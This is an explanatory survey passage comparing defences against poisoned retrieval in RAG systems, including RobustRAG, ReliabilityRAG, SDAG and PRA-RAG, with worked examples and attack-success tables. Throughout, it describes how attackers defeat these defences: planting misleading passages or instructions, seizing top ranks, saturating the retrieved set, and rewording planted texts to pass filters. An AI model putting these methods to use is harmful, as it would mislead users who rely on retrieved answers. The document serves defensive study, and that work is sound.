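*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. The model receives the question with one passage at a time and either answers or abstains. For multiple-choice questions, the system picks the most common answer.

Suppose five genuine passages all say that the bridge opened in 1931, and each misleading passage pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. The middle column shows the votes for 1931 and 1938. The last column shows the votes in the bridge example, where only A and B state the date.

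| Misleading passages | All five genuine passages state 1931 | Only A and B state 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | 2–0 |
| 1 | 4–1 | 2–1 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |

If five passages clearly state 1931, the attacker has to replace three of them to win. In the bridge example, two misleading passages are enough for a tie.

Counting votes is harder when the model writes its own answers, because "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are different strings. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. The first extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those that appear in few answers. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

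This is looser than a vote. With the published settings for short answers, a keyword from a single passage survives unless at least six passages produce an answer. In the bridge example with one misleading passage, only three passages produce an answer, so both dates survive and the model has to choose between them without the counts.

The second method combines the answers as the model writes them. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, and the system adds up the results. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total. Suppose the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 when it reads A and again when it reads B, but gives 1938 a probability of 1 when it reads a misleading passage (treating each date as one token). The totals are 1.8 and 1.0, so 1931 wins. A second misleading passage would raise the total for 1938 to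 2.0, so 1938 would narrowly win a case that the table shows as a tie.

### What the certificate guarantees

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack, so Xiang and colleagues also calculated the worst case. For a simple vote, they assume that the attacker adds k′ misleading passages, which push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones. If the leading answer among the remaining genuine passages is more than k′ votes ahead of the next, no set of k′ misleading passages can change the result, whatever they contain and wherever they rank. This holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the defence.

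When all five genuine passages state 1931 and k′ is 2, the remaining three give a lead of 3, so the guarantee holds. In the bridge example, the lead is 2, which is enough to withstand one misleading passage but not two. An attacker who can edit genuine passages is more dangerous, because changing the date in A moves a vote from 1931 to 1938 and would turn 2–0 into 1–1.

The main tests used 10 passages from a Google search, one of them misleading. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, Mistral 7B with the keyword method had an accuracy of 71% without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. The certificate covered 38% of the questions. Accuracy under two actual attacks was much higher, at 72%, because the certificate allows for the worst possible passage. On Natural Questions, the certificate covered between 26% and 36% of the questions, depending on the model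 and method. With five misleading passages out of 10, coverage on RealtimeQA fell to zero.

These percentages describe a test set. An operator can't check whether the guarantee covers a particular live answer, because the calculation requires the correct answer and a list of passages known to be genuine.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Wei and colleagues tested it against the mixed attack from their ShieldRAG experiments, with one to five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages. The table shows attack success for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

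| Misleading texts planted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 32% | 41% | 55% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 58% |

RobustRAG barely helped from the second text on, possibly because few of the genuine passages stated the answer, as in the bridge example.

Even one misleading passage can determine the combined answer if no genuine passage states the correct one. Zhao and colleagues tested Logic Hijacking, their single-document attack, against a defence similar to RobustRAG. The attack's success rate fell from 82% to 43% on Natural Questions and from 40% to 20% on MS MARCO, so about half of the successful attacks still worked.

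### A graph of contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, the defence by Shen and colleagues, also gets a separate answer from each passage, but it uses the answers only to decide which passages to keep:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A small language model trained to detect contradictions compares every pair of answers.
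3. The system draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of passages with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
5. The model reads the chosen passages together and writes the final answer.

ReliabilityRAG loses less information than a list of keywords does because the model reads full passages at the end. The difference is clearest for long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies without an attack, it scored 80.1 out of 100 for quality with ReliabilityRAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG.

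If the contradiction test never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the passages are misleading, ReliabilityRAG keeps exactly the genuine ones. The genuine passages all agree, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the passages. Any consistent set that includes a misleading passage has to leave out every genuine one, so it is smaller.

A second theorem allows for mistakes by the test. If at most a fifth of the passages are misleading and the test is accurate enough, the probability of keeping a misleading passage shrinks exponentially as the list grows. But a longer list also requires a more accurate test. The rate at which it wrongly finds contradictions between genuine passages must be below μ/m, where m is the number of genuine passages and μ is a constant below 0.5. That means less than 6.25% with eight genuine passages and less than 1.25% with 40.

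The proof also assumes that the test's mistakes are independent, but wording that makes the test miss a contradiction with one genuine answer would probably make it miss contradictions with the others too.

Shen and colleagues simulated shorter lists with a 5% rate of false contradictions. Misleading passages almost never got through until there were about three in a list of 10 or seven in a list of 20.

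Both theorems count only passages that answer the question. In the search results that Shen and colleagues collected for Natural Questions, an average of 31% of passages contained the correct answer, or about three in a list of 10, so three misleading passages could produce a tie.

The next table shows accuracy on Natural Questions when one of 10 search results was false.

| Model and defence | No attack | False passage ranked 1st | False passage ranked 10th |
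|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 56.2% | 56.4% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B, RobustRAG | 46.4% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 60.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

The attack hardly affected RobustRAG, but RobustRAG's accuracy without an attack was so much lower that the undefended system did better in three of the four attacked cases. ReliabilityRAG had the highest accuracy in all four, though its advantage was negligible with Mistral when the false passage came first.

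To test larger attacks, Shen and colleagues replaced genuine passages that lacked the answer with reworded ones that contained it, then planted instructions in the lowest-ranked passages. With four of 10 passages attacked, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. Both changes favour ReliabilityRAG, because every genuine passage contributes an answer and the attacked passages never rank high.

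### When the attacker holds the top rank

Preferring higher-ranked passages makes sense only if rank is a sign of reliability. Suppose two misleading passages in the bridge example score 0.83 and 0.82. They form a consistent set of two, as do A and B, which score 0.78 and 0.74. The misleading pair wins the tie because it ranks higher. An attacker who can get passages ranked highly therefore needs one fewer passage than the vote alone would require.

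Checking every possible set takes milliseconds for 20 passages but becomes impractical for hundreds. For long lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two passages each, gets an answer from each sample, and builds the graph from the samples. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to be drawn because each passage has 90% of the weight of the one above it. In a list of 50, the top passage has about 10% of the total weight and the last has about 0.06%.

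If misleading passages hold a share η of the weight, a sample of two contains none of them with probability

p = (1 − η)²

With T samples, the probability that at least half are clean is no lower than

1 − exp( −2T (p − ½)² )

as long as p is above ½. An attacker with only the top rank has η = 0.1, which gives p = 0.81 and a lower bound of about 98% for 20 samples. With the top four ranks, η is about 0.35 and p falls to 0.43, so the guarantee disappears.

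In a test with Mistral on RealtimeQA, a planted instruction succeeded about 22% of the time when its passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked 50th. Attacks in first place succeeded less often against RobustRAG. The 22% rate is also much higher than the bound would suggest, because many search results are irrelevant, and after the system drops them, the top passage has a much larger share of the remaining weight.

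Shen and colleagues argue that the top rank is hard to reach on the web because search engines have fought manipulation for decades. This argument is reasonable for popular searches but much less so for a company's own index or a subject that few pages cover.

### Blocking attention between passages

Dekel and colleagues propose SDAG (Sparse Document Attention RAG), which separates the passages inside the model. All the passages stay in one prompt and the model writes a single answer, so SDAG needs no extra model calls.

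Normally, each token can attend to all earlier text, including text in other passages. SDAG changes the attention mask, the table that controls which tokens can attend to which. Under the new mask, a token in a passage can attend only to earlier tokens in the same passage and to the instructions at the start of the prompt. Tokens in the question and answer can still attend to everything before them.

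SDAG stops passages from affecting one another directly, but unlike a vote, it doesn't limit how strongly one passage can affect the answer, and it provides no robustness certificate.

The table shows attack success for Llama 8B on 1,000 Natural Questions items. The researchers put the misleading passages directly into a list of 10. RAGDefender is the clustering filter from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*.

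| Defence | 1 misleading passage | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 47% | 55% |
| SDAG | 10% | 24% | 43% |
| RAGDefender | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Both | 6% | 12% | 14% |

SDAG worked very well against one misleading passage but lost most of its effect with three. RAGDefender was almost equally effective against one, two or three, and combining the two defences gave the lowest attack success in all three cases.

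Accuracy improved less. With three misleading passages, it was 20% with no defence, 20% with SDAG, 38% with RAGDefender and 34% with the combination. SDAG seems to have replaced many of the attacker's answers with other wrong ones.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the benefit to blocking harmful interactions between passages. They found that the model's internal representation of genuine passages was more likely to lead to the correct answer under SDAG than under ordinary attention. But this finding can't fully explain the result with one misleading passage, which they placed last, next to the question. Tokens can't attend to later text, so the misleading passage could not have affected the representation of the genuine ones. SDAG may have helped there by preventing the misleading passage from attending to the genuine ones.

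The method is weaker when a misleading passage closely resembles the genuine ones. With one misleading passage in a list of five, attacks succeeded 23% of the time when the researchers chose the misleading text closest in meaning to the genuine passages, and 15% when they chose the most distant.

### What separation costs

Reading passages separately causes problems when no single passage contains the whole answer. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge opened before the railway station beside it, and one passage dates the bridge while another dates the station. RobustRAG would probably get "I don't know" for each passage, and ReliabilityRAG would drop both passages before building its graph.

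Wei and colleagues' tests without an attack show that the loss can be large. HotpotQA questions require several documents, while most Natural Questions items need only one.

| Model | HotpotQA, no defence | HotpotQA, RobustRAG | Natural Questions, no defence | Natural Questions, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 81% | 46% | 72% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 43% | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 43% | 82% | 71% |

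GPT-4o lost 38 points on HotpotQA and 11 on Natural Questions. Llama lost more on Natural Questions, so the need to combine documents doesn't explain every loss. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each, but leave this for future work. Shen and colleagues did not test ReliabilityRAG on a dataset like HotpotQA.

RobustRAG can also read passages in small groups, which improves clean accuracy because the model can use more evidence at once. On RealtimeQA, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in clean accuracy with the next-token method. But a misleading passage can then make its whole group's answer wrong. In the bridge example, if one misleading passage ranks first and the groups hold two passages each, it is grouped with A, B is grouped with C, and D is left alone. If the first group answers 1938, the vote is tied 1–1,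 whereas separate reading would give 2–1 for 1931.

SDAG does better on questions that need several documents, because the model can still combine passages when it writes the answer. With one misleading passage in a list of five, it raised Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 15% to 23%. It reduced accuracy when there was no attack, but brief further training reversed the loss. SDAG only works with models whose attention mask the operator can change, which rules out most commercial services.

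RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG need a model call for each passage or group of passages, plus another for the final answer in most versions. Each call is short and the calls can run in parallel, so the delay grows more slowly than the number of calls. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in Xiang and colleagues' tests. ReliabilityRAG with 10 passages increased the typical time for Mistral from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

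Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured about 27 seconds per question for RobustRAG and 6 seconds for their own method, PRA-RAG. PRA-RAG avoids the extra model calls by comparing vectors instead of answers. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible sets of three, and finds a set that lies close to more than half of the others. With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions and 20% of the passages misleading, attacks succeeded 1% of the time against PRA-RAG, 9% against RobustRAG and 46% without a defence.

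PRA-RAG's guarantee is narrower, however. It limits how far misleading passages can shift the combined vector, but doesn't ensure a correct answer. It also requires more than half of the sets to be free of misleading passages. With one misleading passage, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, but with two, only 20 are. A simple vote among eight passages that each state an answer would still be correct with three misleading passages, by 5–3.

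### Why saturation defeats a vote

A vote limits the influence of each passage, but an attacker who fills the retrieved set has as many votes as there are places. When Wei and colleagues planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question and retrieved five, attack success on Natural Questions was:

| Model | No defence | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 91% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 76% |
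| GPT-4o | 95% | 73% |

RobustRAG did better in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, where attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 31% of the time when nearly all the retrieved texts were misleading. Voting can't explain that result, since there were hardly any genuine passages to count. The model may have relied on its training when it answered from the keywords.

*Through the Stealth Lens* points out that no defence can guarantee a correct answer when most passages are corrupt, unless it has an outside source of truth. If three passages give 1938 and two give 1931, the text alone doesn't show which group is corrupt, so a better voting rule would not solve the problem. Xiang and colleagues accept the same limit and suggest defending the retrieval step first, so that fewer misleading passages reach the vote.

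Filters that look for clusters have the opposite weakness. *GuardRAG* reports that its clustering becomes unreliable when the system retrieves only a few misleading passages. A filter could therefore remove large groups of misleading passages and leave the remaining few to a vote or SDAG. The results for SDAG with RAGDefender support this combination.

The later stage can't make up for a filter that fails completely, though. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system that runs separate checks when documents enter the index, when it retrieves them, and when the model answers. Together, the checks cut attack success from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the target question from the front of the planted texts and gave them plausible titles. All 500 texts passed the first check, and the full system did no better than one with no defence.

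An operator could also count one vote per source instead of one per passage, but this has the same weakness as a limit on passages per source. The Fudan group paid $14 for posts on five platforms, which would have been enough for five votes.
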